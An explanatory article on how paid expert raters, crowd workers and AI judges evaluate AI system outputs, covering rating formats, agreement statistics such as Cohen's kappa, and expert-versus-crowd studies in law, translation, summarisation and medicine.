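# Paid expert raters in the evaluation of AI systems

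## What is an expert rater, and how does a rating become evidence about an AI system?

Paid expert raters have training or experience in a field such as medicine, law, accountancy or translation, and AI developers and independent evaluators pay them to judge what AI systems produce in that field. Evaluators count or average the judgements over many outputs to get a score, which they use to compare one system with another or with a human professional. They need expert raters because, for much professional work, nobody can list the correct outputs in advance for a computer to check against.

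For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited sixteen US law professors, who wrote and answered 40 contract law questions of the sort students ask after class. The professors then judged pairs of answers without being told who or what had written each. Over 2,918 comparisons, the paper reports, they preferred answers from large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) about 75% of the time.

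An answer key could not have produced that figure, because two good lawyers asked whether a promise is enforceable may reason from different doctrines to different conclusions, and a third may respect both. As co-author Sarath Sanga puts it in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, "Two opposing arguments can both be good." But lawyers share a standard for judging each other's arguments, and the professors applied it.

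According to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), how easily a legal task can be evaluated depends on whether anyone can identify the correct answer and whether the evaluator can observe the relevant information. India's legal exams include some tasks that are easy to evaluate and some that are hard. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues scored the multiple-choice papers with the official answer keys and dropped any year without a published key. To score the long written answers in the exam that qualifies advocates to file cases in the Supreme Court, they had to find five advocates who already held that qualification.

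Raters in such studies usually work blind, because knowing the source can affect their ratings. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students gave two legal documents an average of 4.69 for correctness when the documents were labelled as written by a human and 4.21 when the same documents were labelled as written by an AI. When asked to choose between the two, they preferred the "human" document 35 times and the "AI" one 7 times, and expressed no preference 33 times. Removing the label may not be enough, since length and layout can also reveal that an AI wrote the text. The contract-law team therefore also matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure.

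### Who does the rating

In this field, a domain expert is a rater whom the evaluator chose for training or experience in the subject of the output. There is no common threshold for expertise. For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking models, the organisers wanted raters with a relevant education, professional practice and some familiarity with language models. Their panel included screenwriters, journalists and practising lawyers. The copy-editors who marked texts for *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) each had 15 to 30 years of experience. A crowd worker is a rater hired through an online platform who does not need expertise in the subject. An AI judge is a language model that scores the output itself, as in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), where a small Gemini model compares an AI system's work with a human expert's.

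Published studies are often vague about which of these people they used and how. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers frequently state how expert the raters were, but often leave out their training, language proficiency and pay, and how closely they agreed. These gaps are worst in studies that evaluate models.

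### Four forms of rating

The simplest form of rating is the scale score. A rater marks each output, say from 1 to 5 for accuracy, and the system's score is the average mark. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), lawyers' marks averaged 4.25 for OpenAI's 4.1 mini and 3.96 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The difference was statistically significant in a Wilcoxon test on the two systems (p = 0.001), but not in Tukey's test, which allows for comparisons among several systems (p = 0.15).

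Another weakness of scale scores is that some raters are harsher than others. Among the five Indian advocates in Juvekar and colleagues' study, one gave a human candidate's script on court practice 69 marks and another gave the same script 98. They agreed more closely on the order, as all five gave that candidate a higher total over three papers than Gemini 2.5 Pro, by between 9 and 50 marks.

In pairwise comparison, a harsh rater and a lenient one can agree, because each only has to say which of two outputs is better, or that they are equal. The system's score is its win rate, which depends on how ties are counted. Suppose a model wins 40 comparisons against human work, ties 10 and loses 50. Its win rate is 40% if ties count for nothing, 45% if they count as half a win and 50% if they count as wins. *Joules-to-GDP* uses the last of these, the win-tie rate, which it takes from OpenAI's GDPval,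 a test built on tasks from 44 occupations. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had specialists rank unlabelled work. A win rate also depends on the opponent, since a win over a weak answer counts the same as a win over a strong one. Both outputs in a pair may be unfit for use, and the win rate would not show it.

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a rater uses to mark an output. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by level of detail into those with one overall verdict, those with separate scores for several qualities, and those with "atomic" criteria that an output either meets or fails. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) uses atomic criteria for its 1,100 legal and financial tasks. For each task, a professional wrote 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria and gave each a weight from −10 to +10, with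 negative weights for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

In an invented example, a rubric gives 9 points for naming the right filing deadline, 5 for warning of an exception and 2 for a plain summary, and takes off 6 for citing a repealed statute. An answer that gives the right deadline and a plain summary but cites the repealed statute earns 9 + 2 − 6 = 5 of a possible 16 points, or 0.31. Akyürek and colleagues average the scores over all tasks and clip the result to between 0 and 1.

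"Expert evaluation" can mean that experts only write the rubric or that they also apply it. In PRBench, experts wrote the criteria and an AI judge checked the answers of 20 models against them, so the experts made their judgements before any of those answers existed. In *ProfBench* (2025), human experts also checked the responses, covering more than 7,000 response-criterion pairs. A fault that no expert foresaw when writing the rubric can more easily go unnoticed when an AI judge applies it than when experts do.

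Error annotation is the most laborious form of rating. The rater marks each faulty stretch of text, names the type of error and grades its severity. Translation researchers rely on it heavily. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), professional annotators marked errors in the source text, the translation or both, and two annotators covered every segment. To get a score, the evaluator sets a penalty for each severity, such as 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, then calculates the average penalty per segment. A lower score is better. The method also works outside translation. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, copy-editors labelled faults in English prose with a set of codes.

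In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had raters judge the same eight texts by four models using four forms, including scale scores and pairwise comparison. GPT-4 came first and Mistral-7B last under every form. The two middle models changed places under pairwise comparison, but with only five raters per form, none of them specialists, this could easily be chance. The burden of pairwise comparison was clearer. Eight texts make 28 pairs, and several people who had to compare them all found it exhausting and began to skim.

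### Ratings for measuring and ratings for training

Developers can use the same judgements to train a system as well as to measure it. In measurement, the ratings describe a system that stays fixed, whereas in training the developer uses them to adjust the model until it produces more of what the raters preferred. Chen and colleagues trace the use of rubrics first as instruments of evaluation and then as a source of reward during training.

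The same market supplies expert raters for both training and evaluation, because the two jobs need the same skill. Scale AI, the company that published PRBench, built its business on selling labelled data for training, and *Eye of Judgement* gave preference to evaluators who had already helped to create a training set. But if the same questions or criteria are used for both, a model trained on a rubric will score well on it whether or not its work has improved in general. Evaluators can guard against this with a held-out set, a group of test items that developers never see. Akyürek and colleagues published all 1,100 of their tasks but kept a further private set, which they can use to check whether later models show signs of having trained on the public one.

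### Agreement, with chance taken out

One rater's judgement might reflect only that rater's quirks, so evaluators give some outputs to two or more raters and measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often, or how closely, their judgements match. The obvious measure, the percentage of items on which raters agree, can be very misleading.

Suppose two accountants each mark the same 100 outputs pass or fail. Each passes 80, and they give the same verdict on 78:

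| | Second rater passes | Second rater fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater passes | 69 | 11 | 80 |
| First rater fails | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Agreement of 78% sounds respectable. But imagine that both had stopped reading and passed four outputs in five at random. They would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the outputs and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and so would agree on 0.68 of them without having looked at any. Cohen's kappa is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved:

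kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.78 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The figure is so low here because, as the table shows, the second accountant failed only 9 of the 20 outputs that the first failed. They agree mostly about the good outputs, which are plentiful, and much less about which ones are bad, which is probably what the client wanted to know. If each rater had passed only half of the outputs, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 78% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.56.

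Raw agreement overstates reliability even more when pass rates are higher. If two raters each fail 5 of 100 outputs, but never the same ones, they agree on 90% of the outputs, yet their kappa is about −0.05.

Some statisticians think kappa overcorrects for chance agreement here. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes the "kappa paradox", in which raters agree on nearly everything and still get a kappa near or below zero. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the effect is evident once one category contains more than about 60% of the items, and that an alternative coefficient, AC1, is steadier. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, and for the two accountants it is about 0.68, more than double their kappa. Neither number is a mistake, but a reader can't tell what happened from one coefficient alone and needs the pass rate and the full table.

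Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. For larger groups, Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Fleiss' kappa when everyone rates every item and Krippendorff's alpha when each rater sees only some of the items. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a version of alpha for error annotation because its annotators must decide where each error begins and ends as well as what to call it. Values well below 1 are normal in careful work. Two experts who applied PRBench rubrics to the same answers reached an average kappa of 0.589. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues had researchers extract plain facts about rating procedures from published papers, the researchers' alpha was 0.585.

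### Reliability and validity

Agreement is evidence of reliability, the consistency of ratings across raters or occasions. Reliability is separate from validity, which is whether the ratings measure the quality they are meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts how the distinction came from psychology, where researchers had to ask whether a questionnaire captured a trait that nobody can observe directly. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) warns that an evaluation may cover only the part of a quality that is easy to measure, and this warning applies to any rubric.

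Suppose two pharmacists grade chatbot answers to patients' questions using a guide that gives one point for each side effect mentioned. They count the same way, so their agreement, measured by kappa, is close to 1. But an answer that lists fourteen side effects and misses a dangerous interaction with the patient's blood thinner will score higher than a short answer that warns about it. The ratings are highly reliable but don't measure whether the advice is safe. If the pharmacists instead rated whether they would let the answer reach a patient, they would probably agree less often, but their ratings would be a better measure of safety.

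Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by level of violence and worked hard to get their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Low agreement is harder to interpret. If raters are careless, their marks are mostly noise and cannot track quality. Averaging over more raters will reduce that noise, but it will not correct an error that the whole profession shares. If raters are competent but weigh things differently, their disagreement is information about the work. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) uses ratings from three communication specialists, who each made 1,050 judgements of conversations. The specialists mostly agreed, and the paper takes their median as its reference point,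 but it argues that their reasonable disagreements are a reason not to treat expert ratings as the truth.

### From crowds to specialists

In the late 2000s, researchers began to buy labels in bulk from online marketplaces, mainly Amazon's Mechanical Turk, for a few cents each. They gave every item to several workers and took the majority answer, so that individual mistakes cancelled out. This works for questions that any attentive adult can answer, such as whether a photograph contains a dog. It also worked for early language systems, because any reader could often spot their faults, such as broken grammar or a reply on the wrong subject. Harder professional skills mostly went untested unless a computer could mark the answers. According to *ProfBench*, the field was long confined to mathematics, programming and short factual questions because anything else was hard to verify.

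Once AI systems became fluent, a lay reader could tell that a page of tax advice was clear and polite, but usually not whether it was right. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) leaves crowd workers out of its comparisons because they might not produce satisfactory labels in specialised fields. Translation research had turned to experts early, with guidelines for professional error annotation that date from 2021. Chen and colleagues place the wider shift from single overall verdicts to explicit criteria in the years up to 2023. By the autumn of 2025, expert panels had become large and specialised. ProfBench used physicists and chemists with doctorates and MBA holders in finance and consulting, while PRBench used 182 legal and financial professionals.

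## Do experts and crowd workers reach different verdicts?

Expert panels cost more than crowds and take longer to assemble, so it matters whether a crowd would give the same scores. Researchers have tested this by having both groups rate the same items. On simple questions about everyday language, the averaged answers of a few crowd workers are about as good as one expert's. On summaries, translations and supportive conversations, the two groups often disagree, sometimes enough to change which system ranks first. But the experts in these studies usually also had more time, more training or a different procedure, so expertise may not account for the whole gap.

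### Simple language tasks

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) made an early case for crowd work in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* They took five language tasks that experts had already labelled and paid ten Mechanical Turk workers to relabel each item, always with a number or a choice from a short list. One task was to rate how strongly a news headline expressed each of six emotions, from 0 to 100. The others were to judge how similar two words were, whether one sentence followed from another, which of two events came first, and what "president" meant in a given paragraph.

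For the headlines, the researchers compared raters by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the six emotions, an expert's scores correlated with those of the other experts at 0.58 on average, while a single worker's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.42. When workers' scores were averaged, two workers were enough to match one expert on anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise took nine, and for fear even ten fell slightly short (0.69 against 0.71). Over all the headline ratings, it took four workers to match an expert. The full set of 7,000 ratings cost $2.

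When workers and experts labeled the meaning of "president" in 177 paragraphs, the workers' majority vote differed from the experts' label in only one. The workers were right about that paragraph, where the experts had mislabeled the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in psychology, shows how much averaging helps. If two raters from the same pool correlate at r, the average of k such raters has a reliability of

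k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a single-rater reliability of r = 0.49, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of five raters a reliability of 2.45 / 2.96, or about 0.83. But averaging can't correct an error that most of the workers share.

### Two panels of summary raters

That example uses real numbers for the crowd workers who rated news summaries in *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). Their average ratings were consistent but bore almost no relation to the experts'.

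Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation close to 0 between the average scores that experts and crowd workers gave the same AI-generated summaries. Sixteen systems had each summarised the same 100 news articles. Five Mechanical Turk workers and three experts, all given the same instructions, scored all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The workers needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 97%, and earned $12 an hour on average. The experts had all written about automatic summarisation, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis.

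In one example, experts and crowd workers rated summaries of an article about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. One system's summary said the incident was caught on "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, since it repeated a word but got the facts right. The crowd gave it 2.8 for fluency and 3.2 for consistency. A clean and accurate summary of the same story got 5.0 from the experts on every quality and between 3.4 and 3.8 from the crowd.

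Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalyzed these ratings to see how the split would affect the validation of an AI judge, using several sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. Averaged over the four qualities, the judge's correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest version tested to 0.55 for the largest. Its correlation with the crowd never got much above 0.05 and was 0.04 for the largest version. The experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did. A developer would probably have kept this judge after validating it against the experts, but would have rejected it if they had used the crowd.

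The usual safeguard would not have warned either developer. On coherence, for instance, the reliability of the panel average was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd, so both panels looked sound. To find out what each was responding to, Narayanan worked out how much of the variation in scores went with the system that wrote the summary. The statistic is called eta squared. It is the share of the variation that remains when you replace every score with the average for its system. Take two invented panels, each rating two systems on two articles:

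| | Article 1 | Article 2 | System's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panel, system A | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| First panel, system B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Second panel, system A | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Second panel, system B | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

Both panels' scores average 3.5, and in both the squared distances from 3.5 add up to 5. For the first panel, replacing each score with its system's average reduces that sum to 4, so the system accounts for 0.8 of the variation. For the second panel, both systems average 3.5, so the system accounts for none of the variation. The article accounts for 0.8 of it. Even if the second panel's raters agreed perfectly with one another, their scores would be useless for ranking the two systems.

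The real crowd was like the second panel in this respect. The system accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, depending on the quality being rated, but about 1% of the variation in the crowd's scores, which is what chance alone would give. The crowd's scores did vary with the article, which accounted for 11% to 16% of their variation, compared with about 6% by chance.

If the crowd's average scores have a reliability of 0.83, and system and article together explain less than 0.2 of the variation in them, then roughly two-thirds of that variation reflects consistent opinions about particular summaries, which the experts did not share at all. It is hard to think of a quality that five crowd workers would agree on and three experts would miss. A clerical error that attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the right articles would produce the same pattern.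 There is no evidence that this happened, but Narayanan's checks covered the number of ratings and the agreement coefficients, and would not have revealed it.

The two panels also worked differently. After a first round, each expert reviewed their own scores that differed most from the other experts', and could see what the others had given. As a result, the experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.41, below the crowd's 0.49, to 0.71. Conformity can't fully explain the experts' verdicts, because the AI judge, which had no access to anyone's scores, still tracked the experts. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, and Narayanan warns against reading it as evidence that crowd workers do poor work.

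### Translation

One translation study comes closer to separating the effect of who the raters are from the effect of the rating procedure. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected new ratings for translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. Crowd workers and professional translators used the same scale, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (a perfect translation), and both could see the whole document around each sentence.

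For Chinese-to-English translation, crowd workers ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten, while professionals ranked both human translations above all the machine translations. For English-to-German, both groups ranked two human translations first and second but disagreed about a third, in which linguists had reworded an existing translation as freely as they could. Professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation, while the crowd ranked it fifth, behind two of them. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easier to rate.

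The crowd also gave higher scores and distinguished less between the systems. Its averages for the ten English–German translations ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. Each sentence had only one crowd rating and three professional ratings, but fewer ratings should make the averages noisier, not higher or closer together. A separate group of professionals marked errors in the same translations instead of scoring them, and their ranking was nearly the same as that of the professionals who used the scale. The order of the systems therefore depended much more on who evaluated them than on which method they used.

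The competition's official Chinese–English ranking came from crowd workers, who had compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original. They ranked the human translation last of nine.

Results like these undercut claims that machines had caught up with human translators. Researchers made that claim for Chinese–English news in 2018, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowd rating used older translation systems, so their findings might not apply to better ones.

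By 2026, most of the remaining translation errors were small. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) collected error annotations on 600 English–Russian translations that averaged 9.3 out of 10 for quality. They compared professional translators with native Russian speakers who had advanced English but were not required to have a background in translation. Both groups learned the same marking scheme from the same materials. A third set of marks came from the WMT competition's annotators, who had used a simpler scheme.

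The main measure was span F1, which captures how well a rater's marks line up with an expert's. A mark matches if it overlaps one of the expert's marks by at least one character, and each mark can match only once. Recall is the share of the expert's errors that the rater found. Precision is the share of the rater's marks that match an expert's. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

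If an expert marks ten errors and a rater marks four, three of which the expert also marked, the rater's precision is 0.75, recall is 0.30 and F1 is 0.43. A rater therefore can't get a high F1 by marking only the obvious errors, or by marking nearly everything.

Popov and colleagues took two professionals' marks as the reference and scored the other raters, including a third professional, against each of the two in turn. As percentages, the results were:

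| Raters | Time per translation | Recall | Precision | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | 14 minutes | 46.8 | 44.3 | 45.5 |
| Trained non-professionals, two translations side by side | 5 minutes | 39.3 | 47.1 | 42.8 |
| Trained non-professionals, one translation at a time | 5 minutes | 31.8 | 46.4 | 37.7 |
| Competition annotators | about 68 seconds | 12.3 | 61.9 | 20.6 |

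Professionals match each other on fewer than half of their marks, so the realistic target is 45.5 rather than 100. The experts also marked most of the errors that the competition's annotators marked, but the annotators found only about one in eight of the errors the experts marked.

The non-professionals came surprisingly close. The professionals had also worked with two translations side by side, so the fair comparison is 45.5 with 42.8. That 2.7-point gap is smaller than the five points the non-professionals gained from seeing two translations together. For finding serious errors, however, training in translation made more difference than the layout did. In the side-by-side layout, the professionals found 65% of these errors and the non-professionals found 56%. The competition's annotators found 27%.

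ORBIT, an AI evaluator built by Popov and colleagues, did about as well as the professionals on the same test. It gives a language model a short description of the marking scheme and two examples that experts had marked and agreed on. It scored 48.7 with a single model and 52.1 when one model merged the reports of three. Its marks agreed with those of the two reference experts slightly better than the third expert's did. The researchers put the cost at about a twentieth of what experts charge. Their estimates for 10,000 translations, $1,720 for the three-model version and $48,920 for one professional's pass, imply a larger saving.

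ORBIT did less well at deciding which of two translations was better overall. Its three-model version agreed with the experts 69% of the time, while a fellow expert agreed with them 75% of the time. On English–Italian translations from another dataset, whose annotators mark far fewer errors, its F1 was 18, compared with 23 for a second human annotator.

### Supportive conversations

A rater who spends a minute on a translation may miss an error. In conversations about personal problems, crowd workers and specialists can draw opposite conclusions from the same sentence.

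In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, three communication specialists and a larger number of crowd workers answered the same questions about 200 conversations in which one person described a personal difficulty and another tried to help. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The median kappa was 0.58 between specialists and 0.33 between the crowd's ratings and the specialists' median rating. The crowd's average score was higher than the specialists' on 18 of the 21 measures.

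In one conversation, the helper replied that "we all wish things were different". The specialists called this dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as something that happens to everyone. One crowd worker agreed, but another thought it validated the speaker's emotions, a third that it encouraged the speaker to say more, and a fourth that it showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the specialists found dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding, whereas no two specialists ever disagreed in this way.

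The researchers suspect that crowd workers give people credit for meaning well, while specialists judge the words. But all three specialists also co-wrote the paper, and one had trained with another, so they may agree partly because they learned to listen for the same things.

### Task difficulty, training, time and pay

A German study of restaurant reviews suggests that the gap between experts and crowd workers depends on how hard the task is. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) gave the reviews to crowd workers, students, an AI model and one expert. The simpler task was to identify which aspects of the restaurant a sentence mentioned, such as the food or the service, and whether the opinion was good or bad. The harder task also required marking the exact words for each aspect. To judge label quality, the researchers trained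 language models on each set of labels and tested the models against an answer key by two experienced annotators.

Crowd and expert labels produced similar results on the simpler task but not on the harder one. A fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama, the best-performing kind of model on the harder task, scored 85.6 out of 100 on the simpler task with crowd labels and 86.4 with expert labels. On the harder task it scored 65.5 and 71.5, and two older types of model scored 9 and 13 points lower when trained on crowd labels instead of expert labels. The crowd workers had marked too much text or split one phrase into several. Both tasks used the same platform and paid £9 an hour, so difficulty is the most likely reason for the gap. The size of the gap is less certain, because the expert was a single PhD student who corrected existing labels and needed to change only about 100 of more than 1,400.

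In the summary and empathy studies, both groups had the same instructions, so different instructions can't explain the gap. But the groups may have understood them differently. "Consistency" has a settled meaning for people who write papers about summarisation, while crowd workers have to learn it from a short definition. People can misread even detailed guidelines. In the German study, two students gave a sentiment label to every aspect of the restaurant, including those the review never mentioned, and agreement in their batches was about 50 out of 100, compared with over 80 in the others. In response, Donhauser and colleagues added a warning to the crowd workers' version of the guidelines.

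Training may close more of the gap than the empathy researchers suggest. In one of their four sets of conversations, the crowd workers had received up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice ratings. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* concludes that this did not bring them up to the specialists' standard, citing the question of whether a reply explored the other person's feelings. On that question, agreement between the trained workers and the specialists had a kappa of 0.51, compared with 0.76 among the specialists.

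On the other two questions in that set, however, the trained workers agreed with the specialists more than the specialists agreed with each other, scoring 0.70 against 0.53 on emotional warmth and 0.37 against 0.29 on showing understanding. The comparison slightly favors the workers, because the researchers compared their ratings with the median of three specialists, which is steadier than any single specialist's rating. On the 18 measures in the other sets, where the paper records little or no training, the crowd's median kappa was only about 0.26. This hints that training helps but doesn't test it, because the sets also differ in their questions and scales. It is consistent with the Russian translations, where people without a translation background came close to professionals after learning the same scheme.

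The effect of time is harder to separate from that of skill. The professional translators spent 14 minutes on each translated paragraph, nearly three times as long as the non-professionals and about twelve times as long as the competition reported for its annotators. Perhaps anyone who spent that long would find more errors, or perhaps the professionals took that long because they kept seeing things to mark. Telling these explanations apart would require giving both groups the same fixed time, which Popov and colleagues did not do.

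None of these studies paid the same kind of rater different rates for the same work. The professional translators earned about twice as much per hour as the non-professionals, but they also had to pass an editing test and an interview. In the German study, students who worked for course credits produced better labels on the harder task than crowd workers who earned £9 an hour. Low pay alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the disagreement, although it may well affect who signs up and how fast they work.

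Adding more crowd workers would not necessarily help. In the empathy study, averaging several workers' ratings did not bring the crowd up to the specialists' level. The average of five summary raters was already reliable, so a larger panel would mostly have made the same scores more precise.

### When lay judgement is the right target

All of these comparisons treat the experts as the standard, but experts aren't the right judges for every question. A pharmacist can judge whether a chatbot's advice names a safe dose, but is a poor judge of whether patients can follow the advice, because the pharmacist already knows what it means. Patients should be the ones to test that, preferably by saying what dose they would take rather than whether the text is clear, since people can misread a text and still feel sure they understood it.

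For one set of conversations in the empathy data, the people who had shared their problems also rated how the replies made them feel. On six of the nine measures, the crowd came closer to these people's ratings than the specialists did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The researchers suggest that both the crowd and the people seeking support may have rated generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar even if the crowd had not judged the replies' effect accurately. Even so, the specialists' ratings were a poor guide to whether a reply made its recipient feel heard, and the crowd's were only a moderate substitute for the recipient's own. When recipients can be asked, their answers are better evidence than other people's ratings.

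Some qualities that evaluators measure are only partly a matter of taste. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI assistants leave people in control, for instance by asking what a user wants before acting, or by helping a student reason instead of giving the answer. They had 468 crowd workers rate 900 responses. The workers disagreed considerably, with an average alpha of 0.32 between one worker and the mean of the others. An AI judge reached 0.58 with the mean of all the workers, so the near-zero correlation between judge and crowd in the summary ratings does not hold in every case.

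Sturgeon and colleagues do not regard the workers' ratings as the truth. When they reviewed cases where the AI judge and the workers disagreed, they tended to side with the judge. They would like professional educators to rate responses meant to teach. A student can say whether an explanation was pleasant to read, but a teacher is more likely to notice that it did all the thinking for the student.

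## How are professionals recruited and briefed?

How evaluators choose specialists and how they explain the task to them can both change the scores. OpenAI's GDPval and Alibaba's ClinConsensus each relied on a large panel of professionals. In GDPval, experts compared finished work, while in ClinConsensus, physicians mainly wrote criteria for an AI judge to apply.

### GDPval

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited people from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges. Applicants needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and a record of recognition, promotion and management. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than one in ten applicants went on to write tasks for the full set. The experts had an average of 14 years' experience.

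Each expert turned a piece of real work into a task consisting of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished work that a professional had produced in response. In one task, the concierge of a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a branded PDF that shows staff how to book members' accommodation. The average task took a professional about seven hours.

OpenAI's models screened each draft for problems such as missing files or a task that was too simple, but the author could ignore this feedback. At least three people then reviewed the draft. A generalist checked it against the project's requirements. Someone from the same occupation judged whether the task was typical of the job and whether a colleague could do it with the information given. Another expert sent it back to the author until it was good enough. Each of the 1,320 tasks received five human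 reviews on average. To find reviewers, OpenAI's researchers read all the early tasks and promoted the people who wrote the best ones.

The team recruited additional experts from the same occupations to compare work on 220 of the tasks. These graders saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the work and explained their rankings in detail, taking over an hour per comparison on average. Every model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The best model in the 2025 paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human professionals.

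Experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one grader picks a winner and the other calls a tie. Two graders choosing at random would reach 50%, or more if both tended to favour the human's work. A single expert's verdict on a single deliverable is therefore weak evidence, and the win rate is useful mainly because it averages many verdicts.

The graders' written reasons showed why models lost. The most common reason for Claude, Gemini and Grok was that they had not followed the instructions, whereas GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work more carefully, especially the layout, its win rate rose by five percentage points.

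The graders worked blind, but the models' styles could reveal which work was AI-generated. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The researchers removed model names from the file names but left the style and content alone, because editing them would have changed the work under test. An expert who had used these products might therefore have recognised the AI's version. The contract-law team matched the answers in length and structure, which hides the source better, but the professors then judged answers a little different from those a student would normally get.

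Models have improved a great deal since then. In a 2026 conference summary, Patwardhan and colleagues reported roughly 74% wins or ties for the best model, and still described blind comparison by experts as their method. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported GDPval scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The announcement does not state whether these figures came from experts or from OpenAI's automated grader, which agreed less well with experts when grading OpenAI's own stronger models. The results tables in a later launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, include no GDPval score.

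Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has published more recent results from running the 220 public tasks itself. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* covers models released up to November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856, but the margins of error are about 26 points either way, so the three models are effectively level. The scores are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings is used to predict how often one will beat the other. On the usual scale, a player who is ten points ahead should win about 51% of the time.

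These ratings compare models with one another, so they can't be converted into a win rate against professionals. The judges probably weren't professionals either. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* refers only to a "judge panel", but according to *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, the previous version's panel consisted of language models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower on these tasks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, despite scoring higher on the company's overall index. It also took about half as many steps per task. The Elo rating doesn't show whether the resulting work was worse for a client or just plainer, which a grader from the occupation could judge.

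### ClinConsensus

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) recruited 141 licensed physicians to build a test of medical advice in Chinese. The physicians wrote 2,500 cases across 36 specialties, either from scratch or from real cases with the identifying details removed. Each case has 30 yes-or-no criteria. A case took 8 to 16 hours to write, and another physician spent 2 to 4 hours checking it.

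In one case, a 62-year-old man who has had high blood pressure for ten years has chest tightness on exertion, then chest pain and sweating at night. The criteria include treating this as an emergency, explaining the reasoning behind the diagnosis, warning about the risks of prescription drugs and advising on follow-up. All criteria count equally, unlike in PRBench, where professionals gave each criterion a weight. The team acknowledges that equal weights can't reflect how serious different errors are.

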